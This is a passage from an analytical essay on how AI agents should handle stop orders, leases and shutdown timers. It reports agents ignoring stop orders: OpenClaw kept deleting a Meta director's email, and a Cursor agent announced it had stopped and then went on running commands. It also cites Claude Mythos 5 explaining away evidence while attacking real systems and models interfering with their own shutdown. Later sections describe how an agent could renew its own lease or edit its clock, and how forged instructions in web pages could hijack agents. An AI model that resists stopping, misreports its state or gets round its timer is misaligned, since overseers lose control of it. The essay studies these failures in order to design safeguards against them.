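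But the leaflets may not be independent. Suppose he thinks that, if the war is still on, there is a two-thirds chance that the enemy is running a campaign of fake surrender messages. Assume that he has a 90% chance of finding a leaflet if the war is over or the enemy is running such a campaign, and no chance otherwise. If the war is still on, the chance of a leaflet is therefore 2/3 × 90%, or 60%. The first leaflet is 90/60, or 1.5, times as likely if the war is over as if it is still on, the same ratio as before.

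After that leaflet, he knows that either the war is over or the enemy is faking messages. A second leaflet is equally likely in either case, so neither it nor any later ones can help him work out which is true.

| Evidence | Odds that the war is over | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Five independent leaflets | 7.6 to 20 | 28% |
| Five leaflets that one forger could have made | 1.5 to 20 | 7% |
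| One order in person, without the leaflets | 900 to 20 | 98% |

The first leaflet is true, but it raises the probability the soldier assigns to peace by only about two percentage points. It also raises his belief that there is a campaign of fakes from 63% to 93%. Although he has followed the rule correctly, he is now far more suspicious of the next message.

The same thing can happen with the quality of a message. A family photograph is good evidence only if the enemy probably couldn't get one. Once Onoda decided that the 1952 photographs were a trick, he had to believe the enemy could obtain them, so further photographs would have been weaker evidence. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 similarly explained away signs that its targets were real.

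An order delivered in person can overcome the soldier's disbelief because a forger can't easily produce the officer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Taniguchi would come if the war were over and a 0.1% chance that he would come if it weren't. His visit is then 900 times as likely if the war is over, which raises the soldier's estimate that it is over from 5% to 98%. But the result depends heavily on the 0.1% figure. If the soldier thinks there is a 2% chance that the enemy has captured Taniguchi and forced him to cooperate, the ratio falls to 45 and the estimate to 69%.

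These numbers are invented, and the calculation explains Onoda's behavior in 1945 much better than in 1974. One forger could have printed all the leaflets, but could hardly have produced the broadcasts and newspapers as well, or kept the Japanese army from returning for 29 years. A careful reasoner would have counted these as separate evidence and become much more confident that the war was over before Taniguchi arrived. This also suggests that Onoda's problem in later years was unwillingness more than lack of proof.

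### How far this applies to AI agents

The calculation applies to any agent that has to judge whether a stop order is real. Ten identical e-mails cancelling the overnight migration are hardly better evidence than one, because anyone who had broken into the owner's account could have sent them all. A message through a second channel is much stronger evidence if an intruder would have to break into that channel separately. Agreeing on the proof in advance also helps. Onoda's holdout lasted almost 29 years, but it ended 17 days after he told Suzuki what proof he would accept. The owner of the migration could tell the agent at the start how a cancellation will arrive.

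The soldiers' motives apply less well to AI agents. Yokoi feared execution and disgrace, and Onoda's men saw surrender as a betrayal of their comrades. Training may give an AI agent a bias toward continuing, but there is no good evidence that this bias works like fear or honor, and a pardon has no obvious equivalent for a coding agent. If an agent keeps working after it has recognized a valid stop order, its developers should look for the cause in its training and instructions before considering motives like Yokoi's.

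Onoda also had a real enemy who wanted him to give up. American aircraft had dropped propaganda on the Japanese during the war. Psywarrior's *OWI Pacific PSYOP* reproduces one leaflet that blames Japan's military leaders for the war and says that only their defeat will free the people. The leaflet isn't disguised as an order from a Japanese general, so it only weakly supports Onoda's theory, but propaganda like this made it reasonable to suspect leaflets. Most agents have no wartime enemy, but some encounter forged instructions in web pages and e-mails, so an agent that believed every message would be easy to hijack.

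The holdouts can't show how often an agent would refuse to stop, because they were a tiny, unusual minority. Millions of Japanese soldiers stopped when their commanders told them to, and few people wrote books about them. We also can't easily tell what would have changed a holdout's mind, because we can't repeat his experience with a different message. Researchers can run an agent repeatedly from the same point and change one message each time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

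## Which orders to stop should an AI agent obey?

An AI agent may ignore a stop order even when it is clear who sent it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her agent to stop deleting her e-mail. It kept deleting messages until she went to the computer and stopped it by hand.

### Three orders in three minutes

Yue was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions by chat message, on a Mac mini. She asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot, which shows that the agent began running commands on the inbox without asking. It labeled one of them "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", sparing only messages on its keep list.

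At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued and wrote itself a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

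Accounts differ on how much mail Meta's safety director lost to her OpenClaw agent. Goldman's Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of messages, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only an attempt to delete. The agent's command spared recent mail, so "entire" is probably an exaggeration.

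Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation outgrows the model's context window. The workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass* adds that the instruction existed only in the conversation and would have survived if she had saved it in one of the agent's memory files. The agent later apologized and wrote such a rule into its memory.

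The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued. Yue sent her three orders after the deletions began, so they should have been among the newest text in the conversation. She wasn't sure of the full cause. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

Her post had drawn close to 10 million views by early March, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). The AI researcher David Krueger, who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, used the case as evidence in *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026). But OpenClaw's code suggests that at least one of her orders failed for a more mundane reason.

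### One word too many

Before the incident, OpenClaw's harness could already end a run without involving the model, but only if it recognized the message as a stop command. The code change in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that it accepted single words such as "stop", "abort" and "exit". None of Yue's orders matched, including "STOP OPENCLAW". If she had typed only "stop", the harness would probably have ended the run.

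The developers fixed this almost at once. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and similar phrases in several languages, and began to accept punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" (OpenClaw, 2026). The current list of stop phrases, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also contains "stop don't do anything", so all three of her orders would now work.

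The harness still requires the whole message to match a phrase on the list, so "please stop deleting my e-mail" wouldn't end the run. Strict matching is useful because, if any message containing the word "stop" ended the run, a user couldn't tell an agent to stop at the first failed test without shutting it down. But people in a panic don't check which phrases are on the list, so their orders to stop may not work.

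A message that doesn't match goes to the model. By default, OpenClaw now adds it to the run at the next "model boundary", when the harness next calls the model. Users can also choose to hold messages until the run ends, but then an unrecognized order to stop arrives too late to stop it. Another setting makes every new message abort the run and start a fresh one.

### The agent that said it had stopped

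A stop button can fail too. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a thread from around the start of 2026 on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes asking an agent to find a fault in a Docker container (a package that runs a program in isolation). The user told the agent several times in the chat to stop, then pressed the stop and cancel buttons, but the agent kept restarting commands in the terminal.

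Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that the agent had written "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and then immediately begun checking for cached Python files. They called this a critical bug and suggested closing the terminal by hand, restarting Cursor or, as a last resort, abandoning the chat. The user updated the program and didn't see the problem again, but according to another post it kept happening on a later version and a different operating system.

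Nobody in the thread explained the cause. The agent's reply may have contained a tool call as well as the announcement, in which case the harness would have run the command and called the model again regardless of the text. That wouldn't explain why the buttons failed. They may have interrupted the model but not the commands it had already started, or they may not have worked at all. These two or three posts about one product show that this failure happens, but not how often.

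### A message to the model and a switch in the harness

When a user types an order that the harness doesn't recognize, the order becomes text for the model to weigh against its task, its plan and the rest of the conversation. The model also can't read the order until the harness next calls the model.

Suppose an agent runs a single command that moves ten e-mails a second to the trash for two minutes. Ten seconds in, the user types "please leave my mail alone". The message reaches the model only when the command finishes, after another 1,100 e-mails have been moved. If the harness can kill the command without waiting for the model, and takes a second to do so, only ten more are moved.

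A model may disobey an order to stop even after reading it, just as Mythos 5 sometimes carried on after a fresh reminder of which systems its task covered. In some tests, models have also interfered with their own shutdown while a task was unfinished.

A stop built into the harness doesn't depend on the model's beliefs or goals, because the harness stops calling the model and blocks further tool calls. But the harness has much less information about the work than the model does.

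| | Typed order that the model reads | Stop built into the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | At the next call to the model, if the model obeys | At once, if the harness also kills running commands |
| Wording | Anything the model can understand | A button or a fixed phrase |
| State of the work | The model can finish a step or undo it first | The work stays as it was at that instant |
| Main weakness | The model can misread, discount or never see the order | It may miss processes that run outside the loop |

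That last weakness is common. An agent can start a background program, schedule a job for the next day or launch a sub-agent, and all of them may keep running after the main loop ends. OpenClaw's instructions tell the user to ask the agent to kill background processes, so stopping them depends on the model again. A hard stop can also do damage, for example if it cuts off the overnight agent halfway through converting the live database.

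Combining the two makes sense. The harness could first block new work, then give the model a minute to reach a safe state using only a few permitted tools, and finally end every process the model has started. Unix systems have long been able to stop programs in a similar way, by sending a request to terminate, which gives the program a chance to save its work, and then a kill signal that it can't ignore. In Yue's case, restricting the tools would have been enough to save most of the mail, because deletion would not have been permitted.

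### Who may give the order

A harness usually stops for anyone who can press its stop button. A model that reads messages from different sources has to work out which count as orders. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, settles this by giving each instruction a level of authority. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Source | Example of an order to stop |
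|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation | A rule against helping with a cyberattack ends the job |
| System | OpenAI | A message from OpenAI ends all jobs of a certain kind |
| Developer | The company that built the application | "Stop when the job has cost $50" |
| User | The person using the application | "Stop the migration" |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context can override, such as tone | None |
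| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages | A web page that tells AI agents to stop |

Instructions from a higher level override those from a lower one, and within a level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. Under these rules, Yue's order to stop would have replaced any earlier request to clear out the inbox.

A conflict between developer and user is harder to resolve. Suppose the developer of a backup tool has told the model to finish every backup it starts, and a user tells it to stop halfway. The model would obey the developer if it followed the ranking alone. But OpenAI also tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction, and the developer probably wanted to keep the model from giving up early, not to stop users from cancelling.

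The application assigns each message's level of authority, and the model can't change it. If a web page contains a line that looks like a system message from OpenAI, the line is still part of a tool result and has no authority. If it did, anyone who could put text where an agent would read it could control the agent. A hidden line on a shopping site could stop every agent that visited, or make agents send their users' passwords somewhere. The rule also has to cover orders that look harmless, such as "stop", because a stranger has no right to end or redirect someone else's task.

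If the owner of the overnight migration cancels it by e-mail, the agent would read the message with a tool, so by default the message has no authority, even though the owner wrote it. The owner can avoid this by telling the agent in advance to obey cancellations from their address. OpenAI loosened the default slightly in October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), models may sometimes treat a relevant tool result as having implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Under that rule, the agent could probably pause the migration because of the e-mail, but probably couldn't delete the old database.

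Text from someone with no authority over an agent can still be good evidence. An engineer at another company who tells an agent that it is attacking their live system can't end the agent's task. But the message is a strong reason to think that the agent has gone beyond its mandate, so the agent should stop the attack.

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since October 2025. The December 2025 revision mainly covered teenage users, and the August 2026 revision mainly covered teenagers and being clear about what models can do. The latest revision, on 29 October 2026, reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and changed the guidance on human oversight and side effects. OpenAI's summary of that revision mentions no change to the ranking (reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

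Rewriting the Model Spec cannot remove every limit of its ranking. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the spec, and that the spec describes the model rather than the whole product. The spec can require a model to obey an order, but the harness determines when the model sees the order and whether the order stays in view. An instruction that the model can no longer see has no effect, whatever its rank. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT cuts parts out of very long conversations and that users may not know which parts are gone.

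### When the order might be a forgery

Sometimes the agent can't tell whether an order to stop comes from someone with termination authority. If it demands proof before stopping, it will keep working after some genuine orders.

Let q be the probability that the order is genuine, D the harm of obeying a forgery and H the harm of ignoring a real order. If the agent obeys, the expected harm is (1 − q)D, because obeying does harm only if the order is forged. If it ignores the order, the expected harm is qH. Obeying is better when

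(1 − q)D < qH, or, rearranged, q > D / (D + H)

Suppose an e-mail cancelling the task arrives just before an overnight agent converts a live database. If the e-mail is forged, stopping wastes a night's work, which counts as a harm of 5. If it is real, ignoring it means converting the database against the owner's wishes, a harm of 95. The agent should therefore stop if the chance that the e-mail is real is above 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%, even if the e-mail is probably fake.

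Now suppose the e-mail tells the agent to delete the old database. Obeying a forgery would cause 95 units of harm, while ignoring a real order would only delay the deletion until morning, causing 5. The threshold for obeying therefore rises to a 95% probability that the e-mail is genuine.

| Probability that the e-mail is genuine | Stop: harm if obeyed | Stop: harm if ignored | Delete: harm if obeyed | Delete: harm if ignored |
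|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9 | 1.9 | 93.1 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 4.75 | 90.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 2 | 57 | 38 | 3 |
| 98% | 0.1 | 93.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

An e-mail that is 60% likely to be genuine is therefore more than enough reason to stop the migration, but not nearly enough to delete anything. Onoda demanded that his commander come in person, which meant he would obey an order to stop only if he was nearly certain it was genuine. That standard makes sense only if surrendering to a trick would be far worse than killing people in peacetime.

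A low threshold also leaves room for bad estimates. An agent biased toward continuing might estimate a 10% chance that a stop order is genuine when the real chance is 60%, and it would still stop. But a low threshold wouldn't help an agent like Mythos 5, which explained away nearly all the evidence against continuing. The principal should therefore decide in advance how far to trust each channel, rather than leave the agent to estimate it mid-job. An order fixed before the run, such as the shutdown timer in the Model Spec, largely avoids the question of forgery.

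Forgers can also exploit the rule by sending many fake orders. If one in ten e-mailed stop orders is real, the agent should obey them all. If forgers then send ten times as many forgeries, only about one in 90 orders is real, which is below the 5% threshold, and the agent should start ignoring the channel, including the owner's genuine orders. Reasoning more carefully about each e-mail would help a little, but much less than using a channel that outsiders can't write to.

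### The agent that guards a hospital

One objection is that an agent that stops on weak evidence is easy to switch off. If an agent protects a hospital's network by disconnecting computers that seem to be under an intruder's control, an intruder would first send it an order to stop. A threshold of 5% would let almost any competent forgery through.

Part of the answer follows from the formula, because wrongly obeying an order and wrongly ignoring one cause different amounts of harm. Suppose an agent guards a network. Obeying a fake stop order would leave the network unguarded during an attack, which we count as a harm of 80. Ignoring a genuine order counts as 20, since the agent might be disconnecting healthy machines by mistake. The agent should then stop only if the probability that the order is genuine is above 80%. Stopping may therefore be dangerous for an agent that protects something,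 even though it is the cautious choice for one that is about to delete something.

A high threshold doesn't solve the problem, though. A good forgery might still pass, while a genuine order that looks only 70% likely to be real would fail, and the agent might go on disconnecting patients' bedside monitors.

An agent can respond to an order to stop by pausing safely and checking the order through a second channel, so it doesn't have to choose between obeying and ignoring it. At the hospital, the agent would leave the existing blocks in place but disconnect nothing more on its own judgment, while a simple firewall with fixed rules keeps running. The agent would alert the staff on duty and ask them to confirm the order by telephone, using a number it already had and not one given in the message.

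Suppose that this pause does 2 units of harm, whether or not the order is real, and that the check always gives the right answer. If the probability that the order is real is 70%, the expected harm is 24 from obeying, 14 from ignoring and 2 from pausing. Pausing is the best choice whenever that probability is between 10% and 97.5%. In the migration, where a pause might do 1 unit of harm, the range is about 1% to 80%, and above that the agent should stop without checking first.

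Pausing makes sense only if the pause itself does little harm. If an intruder needs only five minutes and the fixed rules are weak, pausing could be almost as bad as obeying. With these figures, a pause that does more than 16 units of harm is never the best choice, however doubtful the order. Designers of an agent like this should therefore build the safe pause before they need it, and test what an attacker could do during one.

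An intruder could also send a new forgery every ten minutes to keep the agent paused. Once staff confirm that an order was forged, the agent should stop accepting orders from that channel until they have secured it. The second channel must also be one the intruder doesn't control, which may rule out the hospital's own chat. Administrators should keep their own switch in the harness, behind a login, that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The telephone check requires somebody to answer, and at 3 a.m. a small hospital may have nobody on duty who knows the network.

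## What should an agent do when nobody can be reached?

If nobody at the hospital answers the phone, the agent has to act without instructions. Silence could mean that the staff are asleep and want the work to continue, or that they cancelled it hours ago in a message that never arrived. The agent can't tell which, but the principal can decide beforehand what silence will mean. One way is to grant a lease, a mandate that requires the agent to stop at a set time unless the principal renews it.

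### Permission that runs out

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) developed the idea for networks in which many computers keep local copies of a central server's files. The server mustn't let anyone change a file while another computer still relies on the old copy. It can request approval from that computer, but if that computer has crashed or the network has failed, the server could wait forever.

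Their solution was to give each computer rights over its copy for a limited time. In their example, a workstation gets a 10-second lease on a typesetting program. Until the lease expires, it can run its copy without contacting the server. After that, it has to check first. When someone wants to install a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one doesn't reply, the server waits for that lease to expire and goes ahead, since the missing computer can no longer use its copy without checking.

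A lease also lets a principal who can't reach an agent know when it should have stopped. If the lease on the migration ends at 6 a.m. and the agent obeys it, the owner can safely work on the code themselves soon after.

Most earlier systems either checked with the server every time or gave permission with no end date. The Andrew file system switched from constant checking to open-ended permission after the checks overloaded its servers. A computer cut off from the network could then keep using files without detecting that they were outdated.

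Gray and Cheriton showed that short leases give most of the benefit of permanent ones. If a computer reads a file R times a second and its lease lasts t seconds, it makes about 1 / (1 + Rt) of the checks it would make without a lease. They measured 0.864 reads a second, so a 10-second lease removes about 90% of the checks. Total server traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with a permanent lease. Renewals take more effort when a person has to give them, so an AI agent needs a much longer lease than ten seconds.

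### How much overrun a lease allows

Suppose a lease lasts for time L and the agent needs time W to wind down. In the worst case, the principal becomes unreachable just after renewing the lease. The agent then works for another L and winds down, so the overrun is at most L + W. If contact is equally likely to fail at any moment, the average overrun is L/2 + W.

This limit holds only if each renewal names a fixed expiry time. A renewal for "another 24 hours" that sits in a mail queue for three days starts its 24 hours when it arrives. The agent's clock also has to be accurate. Gray and Cheriton point out that a slow clock at the leaseholder is dangerous because the holder carries on after the lease has expired by the server's clock, while a fast one only causes extra renewals. A clock that loses 1% adds about 14 minutes to a one-day lease and more than 7 hours to a thirty-day one.

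In the overnight migration, neither a one-day nor a thirty-day lease would stop the agent at 3 a.m. A two-hour lease would, but it would also stop the agent every night while the owner slept. The choice between one day and thirty matters if the job runs longer than a day.

Suppose the migration turns out to need 60 days. Each time a lease is due for renewal, there is a 2% chance that the owner still wants the work but forgets to renew, in which case the agent sits idle for 12 hours. There is also a 10% chance that at some point the owner stops wanting the work and can't reach the agent. Winding down takes half an hour.

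| Lease | Longest overrun | Average overrun | Expected needless stops | Expected hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 24.5 hours | 12.5 hours | 1.18 | 15.4 |
| 7 days | 168.5 hours | 84.5 hours | 0.16 | 10.4 |
| 30 days | 720.5 hours | 360.5 hours | 0.02 | 36.3 |

The last column is the idle hours plus a tenth of the average overrun. The one-day lease does better than the thirty-day lease, even though it causes more than one needless stop, and the seven-day lease does better than both. If the chance of losing contact with an owner who no longer wants the work were 2% instead of 10%, the thirty-day lease would do better than the one-day lease, losing 7.5 hours instead of 14.4.

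The best length is roughly

L = √(2Tmd / ph)

where T is the length of the job, m the chance of a missed renewal, d the idle time each one causes, p the chance that the owner stops wanting the work and can't get word to the agent, and h the harm of an hour's overrun compared with an hour's idleness. With the figures above and h = 1, this gives about three and a half days. If an hour of overrun does ten times as much harm as an hour of idleness, it gives about 26 hours. An agent that can delete things should therefore have a shorter lease than one that drafts reports.

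### OpenAI's shutdown timer

The Model Spec contains a rule much like a lease. OpenAI (2025) requires an agent and its user to share a "scope of autonomy", which sets out the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must pause for approval. The Spec suggests recording the scope in a form with five fields, which the owner of the migration could fill in like this:

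| Field | Entry for the migration |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Code editor, compiler and test runner |
| latest_time | 6 a.m. |
| max_cost | £50 |
| tool_constraints | No changes to the live database |
| additional_details | Stop if a cancellation arrives from the owner's address |

OpenAI also requires each scope to have a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent must stop and wait until the user agrees to a new scope. In one of the Spec's examples, an assistant booking a trip to London proposes a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to make the reservations, then asks the user to confirm. The agent may not leave the agreed scope even if that seems to be in the user's interest, so if the timer runs out at 6 a.m., an agent that is ten minutes from finishing still has to stop.

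It is unclear whether OpenAI's products enforce this. According to its release notes, OpenAI added the section on scope in September 2025. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behavior it expects within three months, so the timer would have been in use by the end of that year, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully comply.

OpenAI's public tests don't show whether a model would obey its timer. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Spec in 87% of cases, but their 596 prompts cover only text conversations. OpenAI tests agents' behavior separately and internally. It has also revised the Spec since October 2025, so the rule may have changed.

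Claude Code has a similar rule, and the evidence for it is better. Users can schedule a recurring task, such as checking for new bug reports every hour, but Anthropic makes each task expire seven days after it is created. The task runs one last time and then deletes itself, which limits how long a forgotten task can continue. The limit was three days when the feature launched in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*.

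To keep a task for longer than seven days, the user has to cancel and recreate it, or move it to one of Anthropic's schedulers for longer-lasting work. Using Claude Code every day doesn't extend the limit, so a user who has forgotten the task can't renew it by accident.

### Weapons that have to stop by themselves

Governments have set similar limits for weapons, which can kill people after their operators have lost contact. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing", so it has to terminate when no operator can be reached.

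The directive's first edition, from 2012, dealt with lost communications more directly. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost contact, it could still attack targets an operator had already selected, but it couldn't choose new ones.

The 2023 directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so a military AI agent that breaks into computers falls outside it. Limits on time and area also don't settle every question about a weapon's mandate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt them one by one, even inside the area their commander assigned.

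The rules may soon change. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 8 June 2026) seems to report the same order as Just Security, which describes a White House memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The deadline passed around September, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version.

Directive 3000.09 also excludes mines, which have their own treaties. A mine can't receive a stop order, so these treaties require some mines to disarm themselves. Under Hague Convention VIII of 1907, an unanchored sea mine that explodes on contact must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. An anchored one must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. For mines that stay anchored, governments must only do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time, which the convention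 doesn't specify.

The 1996 amended protocol on land mines, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, also sets permitted failure rates. Its strictest rules apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At most 10% of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs out, and at most one in 1,000 of all the mines scattered may still work after 120 days. The same rules apply to anti-personnel mines laid by hand, unless the army fences and guards the area.

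A mine that destroys itself after a set time can still injure anyone who steps on it before then. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits its members from using any anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. Similarly, it may be better to withhold a dangerous tool from some agents than to grant it for a short time.

### Drones that lose their radio link

A civilian drone would fall if it switched off when it lost contact, so many consumer models hover, land or fly back to their takeoff point, depending on what the pilot chose before the flight. The European Union's 2019 design rules require several classes of drone to have a reliable method for recovering a lost link or ending the flight in a way that reduces the danger to other people.

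Even a simple procedure depends on the pilot getting the details right. A drone that flies home needs a preset height that clears the buildings and trees on the way. If the pilot launched from a boat that has since moved, the drone may return to open water.

The lost-link procedure can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from following its preset return procedure, and it flew into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control about half an hour later. Developers should deliberately cut the link during testing and check the agent's response as carefully as they check its performance on the task.

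### Judgment instead of a clock

American agency law mostly relies on judgment. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, authority ends once the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Suppose a landowner authorizes a broker to sell a field for $100,000 and then leaves on a long voyage. The next day, the broker learns that a neighbor has struck oil. The landowner hasn't sent any message, but the broker should realize that the landowner no longer wants to sell at that price.

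The test is what the agent *should* conclude from what it knows, so a sincere but unreasonable belief doesn't preserve its authority. Even the principal's death ends that authority only once the agent has notice of it, so under this rule alone an agent that hears nothing could keep acting for a long time. The older Restatement (Second), from 1958, partly addresses this problem by ending authority with no set term after a reasonable period.

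An agent that uses judgment can stop much sooner than one that relies on a clock. If the overnight agent has 20 hours left on its lease and sees an e-mail with the subject "Migration cancelled", it should stop at once. An agent that uses judgment can also respond to changes that nobody thought to list, such as the oil.

A time limit, however, still works when the agent's judgment fails. Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was attacking real systems and explained most of it away. A lease that ended the run after two hours would have stopped it then, whatever it believed, but would not have prevented the harm it did in those two hours.

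A lease and the agent's own judgment work well together if judgment can only shorten the lease. The agent can stop early if it suspects the owner has lost interest, but it has to stop on time even if it feels sure the owner would want another day. It may be wrong about that, and the lease is meant to guard against such mistakes.

### Stopping without leaving a mess

The most practical objection to leases is that stopping midway can do more harm than finishing, for example if the migration's lease runs out halfway through converting the live database.

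The agent therefore needs a safe stopping state, in which the work won't get worse if left alone and another person or agent can resume or undo it. For the migration, the old system would still be running, the converted modules would be in a separate copy of the code, and no background process would still be making changes. A log would list the finished modules, the failing tests and the next step.

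Reaching such a state takes preparation. The Model Spec tells agents to plan for an abrupt shutdown before they take any irreversible step, for example by backing up the data, trying the step in a dry run, and recording what they did and how to reverse it. These precautions also help if an agent crashes and has no time to wind down.

An agent should also check the remaining time before it starts anything it can't safely interrupt. Suppose converting the database takes 40 minutes and restoring the backup takes 30. The agent needs 70 minutes in case the conversion fails at the very end and it has to restore everything. If the lease ends at 6 a.m., the agent shouldn't start the conversion after 4:50. If it reaches this step at 5:15, it should leave the database alone and use the remaining time to write its log.

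This makes the end of the lease less useful, since the agent may have little to do for the last hour. It also relies on good estimates. If the conversion takes two hours instead of 40 minutes, the agent will still be converting at six, so a harness should allow a short extension only for restoring the backup.

Some tasks cannot be stopped safely partway through. A drone in flight or a robot holding a patient has to keep acting after its lease expires. Its principal should therefore authorize a fixed fallback in advance, such as landing the drone or lowering the patient onto the bed. The agent may complete the fallback after the lease expires but may not resume the original task.

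### Keeping the clock away from the agent

A lease doesn't reliably stop an agent that can renew it. Claude uses the tools that create and delete Claude Code's scheduled tasks, so in principle it could replace a task that is about to expire with an identical one. An agent with control of its computer might also change the clock, edit the expiry date or schedule a program to restart it in the morning. It could do this without any wish to survive, if it has learned to clear away obstacles to finishing its work and treats the expired lease as one of them.

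The clock should therefore run somewhere the agent can't write to, and only the principal should be able to issue a renewal. In the simplest version, the harness stops calling the model and ends the agent's processes when a timer runs out. But this may leave something running, such as a job the agent started on another machine.

The company could back up the timer with a safeguard that works differently, an approach used in the 1996 mines protocol. If a mine's self-destruct mechanism fails one time in 10 and its battery independently fails to run down one time in 100, both fail only one time in 1,000. A software agent's equivalent of the battery is a set of temporary credentials. The migration agent could be given a password that expires at 6:30, half an hour after the harness's timer, and need it to access the code and the database. A process that the timer missed might keep running, but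 it could no longer change anything that needs the password. The two safeguards would have to be separate, because an agent that could edit the settings for both could disable both.

Renewal can also become automatic without the agent doing anything. Gray and Cheriton noted that if computers renew leases before they expire, an idle computer will keep renewing leases on files it isn't using. An owner who writes a script to renew the migration every morning has effectively given the agent a permanent mandate.

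An owner who taps "renew" without reading isn't much better than one who can't be reached, and many users treat permission prompts that way. Renewal requests should therefore be rare enough to deserve attention, and each should show what the agent has done since the last one, what it has spent and what it plans to do next. If the owner ignores the request, the lease expires, whereas many of today's harnesses wait indefinitely for an answer.

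### When silence is part of the attack

Some tasks matter most when the agent has lost contact. Onoda's superiors gave him orders with no end date because they expected to lose touch with him and wanted him to keep fighting. A one-year lease would have released him in December 1945, after the war had ended. But if the war had still been on, the Americans could have ended his resistance just by preventing his superiors from reaching him to renew the lease.

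The agent guarding the hospital's network has the same problem. If it stops whenever its lease runs out, an intruder only has to block the renewals and wait. Nobody gains from cutting off a migration agent, so a lease suits that job much better.

A longer lease makes the intruder wait longer, but it also lets a faulty agent do more damage before it stops. A better solution is to narrow the agent's mandate when contact is lost, and end it only if the silence continues. Ukraine's drones had such a limited mandate in the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields. According to Just Security, they could adjust their course and complete an attack after losing the pilot's signal, but operators still selected the final groups of targets.

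The hospital could similarly use a fallback mandate that starts if a renewal is missed. For the next 12 hours, the agent could disconnect office computers that show clear signs of an attack, since staff can reconnect them later, but it couldn't touch bedside monitors or change its own permissions. After that, it would switch to the safe pause described earlier.

An intruder who knows the rules could wait out the 12 hours or attack through the monitors, so the fallback only gives the hospital time to respond. The hospital should use that time to reach someone, for example by having the agent's timer set off an alarm on a separate telephone line when nobody renews the mandate on schedule. If an attack could last all weekend, the hospital needs a person on call who can renew the mandate or take over.

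## Who decides when several agents share one task?

The person on call at the hospital may have to control a team of agents. An agent with a long job often starts sub-agents to do parts of it, and these can start others. The lead agent, which took the job from the principal, may report success while some sub-agents are still working. If the principal stops the lead agent, the sub-agents may keep running.

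The lead agent works under a mandate from the principal and can't give a sub-agent more permission than the lead itself has. The lead can end a sub-agent's part of the job, but the sub-agent can only claim to have completed it. If the principal ends the whole job, every sub-agent's mandate ends too. This division of authority is fairly simple, but it is hard to find out what the other agents are doing and to get word to them.

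Suppose the lead on the overnight migration starts a tester and a converter, which rewrites the code. The converter starts a billing agent to handle the billing modules. To find out whether the team has finished, the lead asks each sub-agent in turn. The converter and the tester reply that they are idle. Then the billing agent sends the tester a fix to check, becomes idle, and reports this when the lead asks. Each reply was true when it was given, but the lead would be wrong to conclude that the team has finished, because the tester is working again.

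### The Dijkstra–Scholten algorithm

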